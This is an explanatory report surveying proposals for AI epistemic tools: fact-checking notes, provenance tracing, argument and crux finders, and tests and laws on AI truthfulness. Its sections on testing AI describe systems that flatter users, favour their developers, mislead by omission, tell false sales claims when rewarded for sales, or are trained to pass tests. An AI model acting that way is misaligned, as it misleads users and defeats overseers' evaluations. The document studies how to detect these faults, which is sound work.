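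Human ratings are much harder to supply than notes. In R Street's data, AI-written notes needed about 304 ratings for each one that X displayed, and human-written notes needed about 908. An article on a small website will never attract hundreds of raters, so almost all of its notes would rest on predicted reactions. A rule that requires agreement will also block some true corrections because one side dislikes them. In October 2026, the monitoring company NewsGuard found that even on X, 93.1% of the false claims it had identified about the US midterm elections had no note, according to EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026).

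### Following a claim back to its source

Coefficient Giving asked for fact-checkers and fact-tracers. Both search for a claim's sources, and then for the sources of those sources. A fact-checker then assesses whether the evidence supports the claim, while a fact-tracer reports where the claim came from, such as the first mention of a common belief or the primary source of a quotation.

For the column, a fact-tracer would show the survey question beside the newspaper's wording and the columnist's, and let the reader judge. People who distrust the tool's makers can check each step, which is an advantage on political subjects. But a trace takes longer to read than a verdict, and finding the source of a claim doesn't show that the source was right.

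Forethought's proposed provenance tracing software would trace every claim in a document to its source. It would split the text into single claims and label each one as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion. It would follow the citations and estimate the likely source where the author gave none. Then it would score the reliability of each step, with lower scores for conflicts of interest and for sources that cite one another in a circle. Public databases would store the results so people could object to individual steps and other programs could build on them.

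Tracing claims to their sources can prevent double counting. Suppose three newspapers report that companies left Norland, and each report is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, a reader who thought the claim 50% likely should raise that to 89%. If all three newspapers copied one survey, their reports count as one, and the reader should raise it only to 67%.

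Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier to building the system but worries that errors will accumulate. Software that gets each step right 95% of the time will get a chain of five steps right only about 77% of the time. The system is also complex and makes the most sense at a large scale, so its builders would get little early feedback. Forethought therefore suggests building parts that are useful alone, such as a program that splits documents into claims, or a version of Wikipedia that records where each claim came from. Early customers might include developers whose AI systems look up facts in a database.

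Writers and publishers could make their texts easier to trace by attaching details of origin and authorship, as *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* recommends. The guarantee behind those details could range from the author's reputation to a cryptographic proof. Tracing older texts would still involve guesswork.

### Misleading wording and unreliable speakers

Forethought proposes rhetoric highlighting to flag problems too small to deserve a note, such as loaded words, selective quotation and misleading statistics. The software would identify each claim, fetch the relevant passage from any cited work, check for different kinds of fault, and show only the most useful warnings. For the column, it might warn that the study covered only one AI system.

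Writers could use the same software before they publish. Forethought suggests a plug-in that warns them about ambiguous phrasing, and a button that checks a citation against the cited paper. In Forethought's example, annotating an hour's reading would take 3 million tokens and cost from $1 to hundreds of dollars at late-2025 prices. That is too much for most individual readers, but much less of a problem for a popular article, which the software would need to annotate only once.

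A list of rhetorical faults is a poor guide to truth, though, because a claim can be true or false whether its tone is emotional or calm. Finnveden's two lists for Forethought include a better approach, Tom Davidson's proposal to train AI systems to manipulate people and then learn to detect the techniques they use. Finnveden's January 2024 version would single out arguments that persuade people equally well whether the conclusion is true or false. If the word "madness" turns readers against good laws as easily as bad ones, it deserves a warning. His August list recommends starting such experiments soon, because researchers can't easily use past-casting when they study people.

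Reliability tracking rates the speaker instead of the text. In Forethought's design, software collects a public figure's past statements and sorts a sample of them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It then compares the claims with primary sources, the predictions with events, and the promises with what the person did. It might show that someone is reliable on one subject but regularly overpromises on another.

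Such ratings need a long record. If 6 of the columnist's 20 earlier predictions came true, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Forethought expects to need between hundreds and tens of thousands of statements per person, at a cost of anything from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. It foresees several other difficulties and has a tentative answer to each:

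- Many statements are vague. The software could average its scores over the plausible meanings.
- People dispute the facts. Users could choose which sources to trust, or the software could mark the subject as controversial.
- Speakers could protect their ratings by saying only dull things or by deleting old mistakes. Separate scores could reward interesting claims and expose deletions.
- People with bad ratings might sue, attack the tool or set up rival ones. Its makers could publish their whole method in advance.

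Letting users choose their sources would undermine the argument that ratings encourage honesty. If each political camp sees ratings that favour its own side, a bad rating does a speaker little harm. The problem is smaller for some of the first customers Forethought has in mind, such as investors who trade on companies' statements, because they lose money if they choose sources that confirm what they already believe.

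### Reaching people who would not look

The tools for readers do the most good when many people use them, but Forethought recognises that most people won't seek them out. It hopes someone might sell protection from manipulation as others sell antivirus software. Otherwise, social media companies and browser makers could build the tools into their products, or experts could use them on everyone's behalf, much as weather satellites improve forecasts for many people who never look at the data.

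When Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut announced the proposals in *Some tools for collective epistemics* (2026), a commenter, mako yass, objected that browser extensions almost never become widely used. Even ad blockers, which appeal to nearly everyone, are used by only about 30% of internet users, he estimated. He added that developers had already built systems for annotating the whole web, and that unmoderated comments would put readers off. Henry Stanley, who was building such an extension, suggested starting with the top 20 posts on the technology site Hacker News, so that contributors could expect someone to see their notes. Another commenter wanted to put the tools inside AI assistants instead.

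Building notes into a platform has the best record so far. Meta replaced its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, as Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*. However, the platform controls the system. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, found that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate its notes.

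### Taking an argument apart

An argument can be bad even if its facts are right. *Hackathon categories* describes two tools that would help readers see this. One is Goldhaber's factual claim identifier, which would list the factual claims in a text and show where each one appears. It could then check them, or have AI systems and experts debate the ones that matter most to the argument. Goldhaber suggested testing it on Wikipedia articles by comparing its results with the disputes on their discussion pages.

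The argument parser sorts a text into parts such as assumptions, evidence, inferences and values, and maps how they connect. It might lay out the start of the column like this:

- **Evidence:** tests missed half the flaws in one study.
- **Unstated assumption:** a test that misses half the flaws is not worth having.
- **Conclusion:** outside tests are a failure.

Once stated, the assumption looks weak, because the tests also caught half the flaws. But the columnist may have meant something milder, such as that tests are not enough by themselves. A parser that supplies too strong an assumption attributes a worse argument to the author than the one the author made. The hackathon document therefore proposes that the parser mark unclear passages.

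Coefficient Giving's argument analysers would be more useful to writers. As well as dividing up a text and spotting errors, they could suggest counterarguments or ways to strengthen the case. But a columnist could use the latter to make a false conclusion more persuasive.

In *Announcing RoastMyPost*, Gooen (2025) released a working version of a tool he had outlined earlier. Separate AI critics check a document's facts, links, arithmetic and forecasts, look for logical fallacies, and comment in the margin. Gooen warned that they raised many false alarms and recommended using them to find possible problems for a person to review.

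One user complained that the panel marked a sentence in his introduction as unsupported, even though most of the post went on to support it. The software splits a post into chunks and checks each one separately, which makes such mistakes likely. Another user found the comments somewhat useful for seeing how readers might misunderstand a draft. The critics ran mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

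False alarms are a particular problem when most claims are true. If 5 claims in 100 are false, and a critic catches 4 of them but also flags a tenth of the true ones, fewer than a third of the claims it flags will be false. In the hackathon's "Honest Friend", one AI system looks for the most damaging criticisms of a draft, and another explains them sympathetically to the author. One variation might reduce false alarms, because the systems first discuss how serious each criticism is and can drop the minor ones.

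In January 2024, Finnveden proposed applying the same scrutiny to a person's own beliefs. Users would give an AI system a lot of information about their views, and it would search for contradictions or double standards. For example, it might find that a reader who agrees with the column also supports aircraft inspections that miss some faults. Another tool would simulate opposing viewpoints well enough to pass an "ideological Turing test", meaning that people who hold a view can't tell the simulation from a real supporter. The reader could ask it how a supporter of the law would answer the column. Finnveden wanted researchers to test whether these tools help people answer difficult questions. Users of the first tool would have to trust whoever stores the detailed record of their opinions.

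### Finding what two people disagree about

The crux finder is for two people who keep talking past each other. A crux is a belief that would change someone's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. *Hackathon categories* describes the following loop:

1. An AI system interviews each person separately about the subject.
2. It drafts a synthesis that sets out where their views differ.
3. It suggests hypotheses about what causes the differences.
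4. It considers whether each hypothesis is a plausible explanation.
5. It writes a "Round 1" synthesis, with a summary of both views and the few most plausible hypotheses.
6. It returns to each person separately, asks how far they agree with the synthesis, and collects any further thoughts.
7. It repeats steps 2 to 6 to produce a Round 2 synthesis, and continues in the same way.

Suppose the columnist goes through this with an engineer who supports the law. The first synthesis might list three possible sources of disagreement: how many flaws the tests catch, how much danger is acceptable, and whether companies will leave. In the second interviews, the columnist says the law would be fine if companies stayed, and the engineer says it would be a mistake if a third of them left, so whether companies will leave is a crux for both.

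The hackathon organisers wanted to see whether the synthesis stops changing after two or three rounds. That would be weak evidence of success, because two people may accept a neat summary that misses the real cause of their disagreement. A better test would be to give them good evidence about the supposed crux and see whether either changes their mind about the law.

Other versions would have AI systems play both people, which is cheaper but less realistic. Still others would analyse public disagreements. At the hackathon, Tilman Bayer used an AI model to look for shared cruxes in a weekly *New York Times* debate between a conservative and a liberal columnist. According to Manifund, he thought the results held up well in informal checks. Public arguments are harder to analyse because people may give reasons they don't believe.

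Coefficient Giving's "arbitrators" have a similar purpose. They help opposing sides communicate and, despite the name, need not rule on who is right. One of them, the "disagree-and-bet operationalizer", reads a debate or a series of opposing articles and suggests bets that the participants could make. Forethought proposes AI arbitration that settles disputes, and "fast facilitation" to help groups find where they agree.

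It might propose this question to the columnist and the engineer: "If parliament passes the law, will at least a third of the country's AI companies move their headquarters abroad within two years?" The columnist thinks the chance is 60%, and the engineer thinks it is 10%. Suppose the columnist pays the engineer $35 for a promise of $100 if the companies leave. The columnist expects to gain $25 (0.6 × $100 − $35), and so does the engineer ($35 − 0.1 × $100). Both would expect to gain at any price between $10 and $60. If parliament rejects the law, they call off the bet.

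A bet gives the dispute exact terms and a date when it will be settled. It also discourages exaggeration, since a columnist who really expects the industry to be "gone within two years" should welcome these odds. But the tool can handle only what people can measure in a reasonable time, and it may pick a question that wouldn't change either person's view of the law. The crux finder can deal with values as well as facts, and using it first would make the bet more informative because it can identify the question most worth betting on.

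However, unlike a note or a fact-check, this method requires both people to want the answer. A columnist whose readers enjoy the fight has little reason to sit through the interviews or bet on the outcome.

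## Proposals for testing and governing the truthfulness of AI systems

Someone who wants to know whether Norland's AI companies really left may ask an AI system instead of reading the newspaper column, and believe its answer. Fact-checkers and argument parsers only partly solve this problem, because most of them run on AI models and have the same faults. Several lists therefore propose tests of the AI systems themselves, along with institutions and laws so that the results have some effect.

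Unlike a slanted columnist, who misleads the readers of one newspaper, a slanted AI system can mislead millions of people in private conversations that no rival hears. In his January 2024 list for Forethought, Finnveden expected AI systems to become much better than people at persuasion, partly because they could learn from far more conversations than any human has had. He also expected people to let AI assistants choose which information reaches them. Some would ask their assistants to protect them from views they find reprehensible, and might never find out if one of those views was correct.

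AI systems are also easier to examine than people, because a tester can ask a model a thousand versions of a question, changing one word each time, without the earlier versions affecting its answers. Finnveden thought people could eventually be far more confident that an AI system has the goal of finding and reporting the truth than they usually are about a human expert, although this might require significant progress in alignment. They could then hand difficult investigations to AI with less fear of deception.

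### Falsehoods a system should have caught

The most detailed early proposal is *Truthful AI* (2021), a 96-page paper by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Lukas Finnveden and colleagues. The forum post announcing it gave two longtermist reasons for the work: there might be a window of opportunity to set high standards for AI systems that use language, and truthfulness is a more concrete goal than "avoiding AI risk" but similar enough in structure that people could learn from pursuing it.

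The paper counts a falsehood as an AI "lie" if something actively selects for it. For example, if a developer rewards a sales assistant only for sales, the assistant may make false claims because they increase sales, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone.

The paper also separates truthfulness from honesty. A truthful system avoids stating falsehoods, while an honest one states what it believes. Suppose that no company left Norland:

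| | It says they left | It says they stayed |
|---|---|---|
| **The system believes they left** | Honest but not truthful | Truthful but not honest |
| **The system believes they stayed** | Neither | Both |

Truthfulness is easier to judge than honesty, because an evaluator needs only the statement and the facts. To judge honesty, the evaluator also has to find out what the system believes. The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues released in 2025, tries to measure honesty. Testers first ask a model a neutral question to learn what it believes, then give it a reason to say something else. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were not more honest.

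*Truthful AI* proposes that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. A rule against all falsehoods would be too strict, because even an excellent system sometimes makes mistakes, and a developer could comply only by making it say very little. It would also be hard to enforce a rule against deliberate lies, because that would require proof of intent.

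It is negligent for a system to repeat that a third of Norland's companies fled when a quick search would turn up the original survey. A prediction that parliament will pass the law is not negligent if all the evidence supports it, even if parliament then unexpectedly rejects the law. The standard becomes more demanding as AI improves, because better systems can recognise more falsehoods. Someone still has to decide what probability of being false makes a statement "unacceptably likely" to be false.

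A system can also mislead people without stating any negligent falsehoods. For example, when asked about outside safety tests, it might always say that testers missed 10 flaws in a study and never mention the 10 they found. *Truthfulness standards and credibility* argues that developers will often give systems an incentive to do this, since most tasks include situations where misleading the user improves performance. It lists fiction, emotional manipulation and implicit suggestion among the methods the standard doesn't directly cover. Users can partly protect themselves by asking the system whether it has left out anything that would change their minds. A truthful system that had done so could not answer "no", but users have to think of asking.

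### Certification and adjudication

*Truthful AI* proposes institutions to evaluate AI systems before and after release. These institutions would certify systems by testing each one as a whole against a truthfulness standard, and would rule on particular statements when someone challenges them.

Neither certification nor adjudication is enough alone. Suppose a certifier checks 1,000 statements from a system and finds no negligent falsehoods. The true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. A system that makes 100 million factual statements a day could then produce 300,000 negligent falsehoods daily, and adjudicators would have to deal with the ones that did harm. But adjudicators only see statements that somebody challenges, and a person whom an AI assistant has skilfully misled is unlikely to complain.

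In his January 2024 list, Finnveden took up the certification proposal and suggested an organisation to run such evaluations. In his August list for Forethought, he wrote that independent evaluators should report what shares of a system's statements are clearly true, debatable and clearly false. They should also report results from AI lie detectors and whether the system contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences.

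### What the tests would measure

The lists propose tests of several properties. Some tests require an evaluator to know the right answer, while others only compare a system's answers with one another. These comparisons are especially useful on political subjects, where people would dispute an evaluator's verdict.

| Property | Test | Needs a known answer? | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Break a statement into claims and check each one | Yes | *Hackathon categories*, Forethought |
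| Calibration | Compare stated confidence with accuracy | Yes | Coefficient Giving, Forethought |
| Informativeness | See whether people know more after using the system | Yes | Coefficient Giving, Forethought |
| Resistance to sycophancy | Change the user's apparent opinion | No | *Hackathon categories*, Coefficient Giving, Forethought |
| Independence from the developer | Swap the company in an otherwise identical question | No | Forethought |
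| Consistency | Ask questions whose answers must fit together | No | Coefficient Giving, Gooen |
| Accurate explanation | Change the factor that the system says decided its answer | No | Coefficient Giving |

*Hackathon categories* suggests measuring precision in units called "microlies". A blatant, unambiguous falsehood counts as one lie, and smaller departures from the truth count as fractions of one. The evaluator splits an ambiguous statement into its possible meanings, judges each, and combines the results.

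The columnist's claim that outside tests "miss half of all dangerous flaws" can be read in two ways. If it refers only to the study, it is true and scores 0. If it refers to tests in general, it goes well beyond the evidence, and an evaluator might score it 0.6. If three-quarters of readers would understand it the second way, the combined score is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 lies. People would score a small set of statements this way and explain their reasoning. An AI model would learn from these examples, then score answers from publicly available systems.

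The total depends on how the evaluator adds up small faults. Twenty statements that score 0.05 each add up to 1, the same as a single blatant falsehood, although the blatant falsehood is probably worse. The evaluator could correct for this by squaring each score before adding. The twenty statements would then total 20 × 0.05² = 0.05, while the blatant falsehood would still score 1.

Developers could also train systems to do well on the test. Forethought imagines a "pedantic mode" for people who need very precise statements. The hackathon document suggests that a system could reason pedantically in private and give the user a more casual summary. But a system can score well on precision by saying little or hedging everything. Forethought would therefore also measure thoroughness and clarity, with clarity penalties for hedging that hides what the system is committed to.

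### A sycophancy test with numbers

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear. Coefficient Giving singles it out because users often like mild flattery, so the market may reward it.

The hackathon document describes an automated test in which the tester asks an AI system the same question several times, with different hints about what the user thinks. Another AI model compares the answers and rates the gap between them from 0 to 10. The tester repeats this for many systems and publishes the results on a website.

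Suppose the question is "What is the chance that a law requiring outside safety tests would reduce serious AI accidents?" The tester adds a different sentence each time. The results here are invented:

| Added sentence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| "I have campaigned for this law for years." | 80% | 62% |
| "I think this law is a terrible idea." | 35% | 57% |
| **Gap between supporter and opponent** | **45 points** | **5 points** |
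| **Rating for the gap (0–10)** | **7** | **1** |

Model A gives both users roughly the answer they want to hear. Model B may not be sycophantic at all. If its answer varies by five points when the tester repeats the question with no hint, the gap could be chance. The direction of the gap also matters. A model that gave the supporter 35% and the opponent 80% would have the same 45-point gap, but its answers would be shifting away from each user's view.

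The hints should reveal what the user wants without supplying evidence. For example, if the user says they have inspected AI systems for ten years and found the tests useless, a model might reasonably lower its estimate. A low score also doesn't show that a model is right, because a model that tells everyone 5% has no gap between its answers.

The hackathon organisers also warned that reproducing the existing research on sycophancy might take too much work, and that any overall score would depend on how much weight each of the many kinds of sycophancy gets. Forethought suggests a different version, in which the tester asks the same question twice but changes which answer would flatter the user. For instance, the user could ask which of two essays is better, claiming to have written the first essay in one test and the second in the next.

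"Flip tests" apply the same method to bias in favour of the developer. The tester might describe a safety failure at the company that built the model, then the same failure at a competitor. Finnveden would also look for subtler changes, such as a system becoming more evasive, changing its tone or relying on very different sources when a question involves its developer's commercial interests.

### Consistency, explanations and effects on people

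Gooen proposed consistency tests for AI forecasters, which would let researchers compare them without waiting to see whether their forecasts were right. Suppose a forecaster gives a law a 50% chance of passing, and a 40% chance of delaying a release if it passes. The chance of both happening must then be 20% (0.5 × 0.4). If the forecaster's estimate for both is 30%, at least one of its three estimates is wrong. Gooen suggested starting with simple sets of questions, then having adversarial testers search for subtler contradictions across subjects.

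Coefficient Giving also wanted tests of whether a model's answers change when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) develops statistical methods for measuring how much such changes affect both an AI agent's final output and the steps it takes to get there. An agent may be capable of a task but fail it when the instructions change slightly, and a single test could miss this. But consistency is only a minimum requirement, because a forecaster that derives all its answers from one mistaken assumption can be perfectly consistent.

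In another of Coefficient Giving's tests, a model explains an answer it has already given. Suppose it answered that the law will probably fail, and its explanation is that the inspectors have too little money. The tester asks again but specifies a generous budget. If the model's estimate hardly changes, the budget probably wasn't the real reason. This test can wrongly count against a model that has two good reasons and mentions only one, since removing either would not change its conclusion. Testers should ask for all the important reasons and change them together as well as separately.

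Coefficient Giving and Finnveden also wanted experiments on whether people know more after talking to an AI system. Researchers could randomly assign some people to discuss safety tests with the system, then ask everyone how many of the 20 flaws the testers found. If only 45% of those who used the system answer correctly, compared with 60% of the others, the system has probably misled its users, even if everything it told them was true. Such experiments are therefore the best way to detect systems that mislead people without negligent falsehoods, but they are slower and more expensive than automated tests and need topics on which researchers know the answers.

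NIST, the US government's standards agency, is developing automated "evaluation probes" that check whether an AI agent's factual claims are well grounded as it makes them. The probes keep a machine-readable record that users can consult when assessing what the agent did.

### Private logs and AI auditors

In all these tests, a tester chooses the questions. Gooen wanted to study real conversations, which AI companies keep in private logs. AI agents working for governments or researchers would search the logs to find out how often a model lied, whether it encouraged users to trust it too much, and whether it used questionable tactics to keep them talking. The last two are hard to test in a laboratory because they may develop over weeks of use.

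People tell AI systems about their health, relationships and work, so giving outsiders access to conversation logs is sensitive. AI agents could read the conversations and release only summary figures, so that no outside person sees the logs. Companies would still have to give the agents access, and the public would have to trust the agents to report accurately.

Gooen's broader proposal is for AI agents to audit organisations, including AI developers. They would check how an organisation uses data and whether it obeys the law, and look for dangerous procedures and corruption. He thought this could be crucial but would be difficult to do well. An auditor needs access to almost everything, so a faulty or compromised one would be dangerous.

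### Gooen's objection to putting truthfulness first

Gooen liked the idea of epistemic evaluations but was "not a huge fan of emphasizing 'truthfulness' specifically", because there was much else to get right. He pointed to his essay on mathematical models, *Enhancing Mathematical Modeling with LLMs* (2024), which he thought applied more widely. It lists accuracy as one of four features of a good model, along with the ability to handle many variables, being easy to understand, and having assumptions that people can change. It also names six benefits, including privacy and how easily an outsider can check the model.

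The essay compares two people who estimate the number of piano tuners in New York City. One says 5 to 20 because it "sounds right", while the other shows each step of a calculation. Even if the two estimates were equally accurate, the second would be more useful, because a reader could find a mistake in it or replace a doubtful number.

This is a good argument against ranking AI systems by a single truthfulness score, but a weaker one against a legal minimum, because a regulator can forbid negligent falsehoods more easily than it can require useful explanations. Gooen's essay itself calls accuracy arguably the most important item on its list. Forethought's epistemic virtue evaluations are close to his position and cover several properties, partly because Forethought thinks stronger models may mostly solve factual accuracy. Forethought also suggests changing the methods from time to time so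 that developers can't train their models to pass.

### Giving people reasons to trust the results

Tests change little if nobody acts on the results. Coefficient Giving wanted evaluators to publish results on accessible websites and keep adding new models, hoping that AI developers would compete for better scores. Forethought proposed rankings that journalists could easily use, since most people would never look them up. Finnveden's January 2024 proposals deal more directly with how people decide whether to trust an AI system.

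One proposal is to train models in a "transparently trustworthy" way, so that outsiders can judge them without relying on the developer's word. Finnveden described two approaches. In the first, each answer comes with a long justification that people can check step by step. If every step holds, the model's reasons for writing the answer matter less. In the second, the developer describes the training in enough detail for outsiders to see whether it introduced a bias. This conflicts with keeping trade secrets, and the training data is too large for anyone to check easily. Finnveden thought Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on a short list of written principles, made some progress because outsiders can read the principles.

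Developers could still misdescribe what they did, so Finnveden also recommended outside auditors and protection for whistleblowers. A government with its own AI experts could repeat important experiments, or even a whole training run. Most people would have to rely on a system's track record or endorsements from people they trust. He therefore wanted researchers to work out what skills government auditors, opposition parties and foreign allies would need to check a developer's claims.

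Finnveden also proposed that researchers describe possible futures to government staff, AI researchers, Democrats and Republicans, then ask which AI systems they would trust and why. The answers might show that people already trust AI too much, in which case it would be useful to explain the reasons for doubt. He cautioned that people are poor at predicting how they would react, especially when their reaction depends on what others think. Showing people real test results and seeing whether they change their minds would be more reliable.

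Two of his proposals are for organisations that do research with AI. One is modelled on GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many people trust because it publishes its reasoning in enough detail for others to check. AI could make this kind of research affordable on many more subjects.

Another proposal is a non-partisan government agency for AI, modelled on the Congressional Budget Office. Congress set up that office partly to depend less on the Office of Management and Budget, whose director the president appoints. Similarly, an AI agency could give legislators an alternative to advice from AI companies or the executive branch. Alternatively, the government could require all the AI systems it uses to be neutral and honest, and have a non-partisan body verify this.

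### Laws on AI persuasion

Finnveden wasn't sure what a good law against AI persuasion would look like. He suggested that when a political campaign pays for live AI-generated content, the law could require the AI to cite a source for every claim or to take the same position with every user. He accepted that this might make campaign chatbots dull, but thought that was plausibly a good thing. He also suggested banning organisations from paying a company to make its chatbot more favourable to them.

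The consistency rule is attractive because a regulator could enforce it without deciding who is right. Inspectors could pose as voters with different opinions and compare what the chatbot tells them. But a campaign could evade the rule by having its chatbot tell factory workers only about jobs and parents only about safety. The chatbot would never contradict itself, but each group would still get a one-sided account.

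A California law and the European Union's AI Act already prohibit some deceptive uses of AI, but neither sets a general standard of truthfulness. As Finnveden noted, California requires some disclosure when people are dealing with a bot. Its 2019 law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm.

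A July 2025 US executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful on factual questions and ideologically neutral. This resembles Finnveden's proposal for neutral and honest government AI, except that the Office of Management and Budget writes the guidance instead of a non-partisan body. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, but a later president could choose a different example and keep the rest of the wording.

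*Truthful AI* identifies political capture as the main danger in its own programme, because whoever controls the evaluators could use them for censorship and propaganda. Finnveden warned that a ban on blatant falsehoods could do great harm if it became a political tool. Defenders of truthfulness standards reply that governments will regulate AI speech anyway, so the standards need only be better than what politicians would otherwise write.

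In a forum discussion of *Truthful AI*, a participant suggested making the standards voluntary and letting users choose among competing evaluators. One objection was that each political camp might then choose an evaluator that confirms its own beliefs. A proposal in Finnveden's August list could reduce that risk. Institutions with different political loyalties would each verify claims about the same AI system, or train their own truth-seeking systems and see whether the answers converge. People would find agreement between opposing institutions much harder to dismiss than a certificate from either side.

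## Which ideas recur across the lists and why

The project lists share many ideas, but most of their authors know and advise one another. How much weight this overlap deserves depends on which ideas recur and how they got onto each list.

### Fourteen ideas across the lists

The table marks each idea in one of three ways:

- **● Named project.** The authors give the idea a heading, list entry or passage of its own, and explain how it would work or why it would help.
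- **○ Passing mention.** The idea appears only as a one-line suggestion, a part of some other project or a general aim.
- **– Absent.**

The table includes only ideas from the main text, not from footnotes or appendices. Gooen's column combines his two forum posts. The last column covers Forethought's overview of its 2026 series and the three articles listed there. Todd has no column because he wrote more about organisations to found than about separate tools. If he had one, it would have a filled circle for forecasting and an open one for past-casting.

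| Idea | Finnveden, Jan 2024 | Finnveden, Aug 2024 | Gooen | *Hackathon categories* | Forethought, 2025 | 80,000 Hours | Coefficient Giving | Forethought, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI forecasting | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Tests of AI truthfulness and reasoning | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | ● | ● |
| Checking claims | ○ | – | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Advice on decisions | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● |
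| Detecting manipulation | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | – | – | ○ | ● |
| Analysing arguments | ○ | – | ● | ● | – | – | ● | ○ |
| Finding or bridging disagreements | ○ | – | – | ● | – | – | ● | ● |
| Writing or resolving precise questions | ○ | ● | ● | – | – | – | ● | ○ |
| AI for philosophy or ethics | ● | ○ | – | – | ● | ● | – | ○ |
| Tracing claims to their source | – | – | – | ○ | – | – | ● | ● |
| Scenario planning | – | – | – | – | – | – | ● | ● |
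| Past-casting | ● | ● | – | – | – | – | – | ○ |
| Non-partisan government agency | ● | ○ | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Laws on AI persuasion | ● | ○ | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Forecasting is the only idea with a filled circle in every column. Tests of AI systems come next, with six filled circles and two open ones. Claim-checking has five filled circles, but Finnveden gave it only a line in January 2024 and left it out that August.

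Tools for arguments and disagreements became common in 2025, probably in part because they had become easy to try. The hackathon organisers noted that anyone could get a fairly good analysis of an argument by pasting the text into a powerful language model. Forethought's March 2025 list has neither kind of tool, though it does include negotiation tools, which help people bargain over what they want rather than work out what is true. Source-tracing first appears as its own project in late 2025. Before that, the closest thing was a "deep source review" that Goldhaber suggested as an extension to his factual claim identifier.

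Only Finnveden proposes a government agency or laws on persuasion. Both need a legislature to act, whereas a small team can start on almost everything else in the table. Most of the later lists were written for founders, grant applicants or people with one day to spare, so the absence of these two ideas is unsurprising and only weak evidence that anyone thought they were bad.

Past-casting has spread a little further. Finnveden gave it by far the most attention, but Forethought's February 2026 article on strategic awareness also suggests collecting historical data with strict cut-off dates. Researchers could use the data to compare methods of forecasting and scenario planning.

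Several lists include AI for philosophy, but Coefficient Giving's later request does not, even though Finnveden helped with it. In January 2024, Finnveden wanted AI to help with questions such as which digital minds deserve moral consideration and when people should stop deliberating and settle on a view. In 2025, Forethought added that poor philosophical foundations could lead superintelligent AI systems astray. 80,000 Hours included "tools for moral progress", which it called more speculative. Coefficient Giving doesn't explain the omission, but it may be because a funder has to judge whether a project succeeded, and Finnveden had already pointed out that many parts of philosophy have no known right answers to check against.

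### Two close calls

Forecasting appears in all eight columns only under a generous reading of *Hackathon categories*. None of the six example projects on the organisers' opening page is about forecasting. Goldhaber's "VoI Forecasting" is in a separate tab with his name on it, and it gets a filled circle because it has its own entry and an explanation. If only the opening six counted, forecasting would appear in seven columns, which probably better reflects what the organisers jointly cared about. Claim-checking would keep its circle, since "Community Notes for Everything" is one of the six.

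The other borderline case is "reflection scaffolding", from Forethought's January 2026 article on tools for individuals. This is an AI coach that asks questions and helps people separate what they want from what they think they should want. It overlaps with AI for philosophy, which Forethought's 2025 list described partly as help with moral reflection. But the coach's sample questions include whether to move to another city for a job and whether to leave a partner. These are quite different from questions about the moral status of digital minds, so philosophy gets only an open circle here.

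### The same idea for different people

Circles in the same row can stand for very different proposals. The next table compares the lists by intended users, the form the projects take and the criteria for a good project.

| List | Main users | Form | What makes a good project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden, Jan 2024 | Officials, researchers, the public | Research, products, institutions, laws | It is urgent |
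| Finnveden, Aug 2024 | AI companies, governments | Mostly research | Its benefits last, industry isn't already doing it, or it impresses AI companies and governments |
| Gooen | Forecasters, researchers, AI agents | Products, tests, audits | Not stated |
| *Hackathon categories* | Readers, writers, people in dispute | Prototypes, tests | Not stated |
| Forethought, 2025 | AI laboratories, nations, researchers | Mostly products | It reduces existential risk, and extra work would bring it forward |
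| 80,000 Hours | Important institutions | Mostly products | The market neglects it, it adds little to dangerous abilities, and it helps more than it harms |
| Coefficient Giving | Lawmakers, officials, executives | Research, products | It is likely to succeed and would affect high-stakes decisions |
| Forethought, 2026 | The public, individuals, organisations | Mostly products | No general test |

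Two lists can both have a filled circle for advice on decisions and still have different users in mind. In January 2024 Finnveden imagined a product that quickly explains difficult events to government officials, so that they can keep up for longer as the world speeds up. Forethought's "deep briefing" has a similar description. It acts like an expert chief of staff, setting out the options, the people with a stake and the main uncertainties. But Forethought's suggested starting points include choosing a second-hand car and finding a place to live. Car buyers are easier to recruit than ministers and give quicker feedback. The plan still relies on the product eventually reaching people whose mistakes could be catastrophic, and Forethought concedes that those who would gain most from a reflection coach may be the least likely to use one.

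One of the six projects in Finnveden's August list for Forethought is to start forecasting or similar work inside AI companies. He expected AI companies and governments to have the best access to powerful models when transformative AI arrives, and he especially wanted their decisions to be well informed. An internal team would also give companies a way to continue this work if outside projects could no longer compete. He was more hesitant about governments, guessing that developers should improve their tools elsewhere first because working with officials would be slower, but he said that someone who knew governments better might reasonably disagree.

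Forethought's tools for collective epistemics need a mass audience to make speakers more honest. Its forecasting and scenario tools are mainly for organisations, where a tool also has to suit a particular person who will risk their reputation to get it adopted.

Some of the proposed tools are meant for AI systems or other software. Gooen wanted information hubs designed for AI readers and writers. Coefficient Giving was particularly interested in model-building tools for AI forecasters, because it expected AI to do a growing share of forecasting. Forethought believed provenance tracing would be most powerful as a foundation for other software. These projects could be valuable even if the public never uses them directly.

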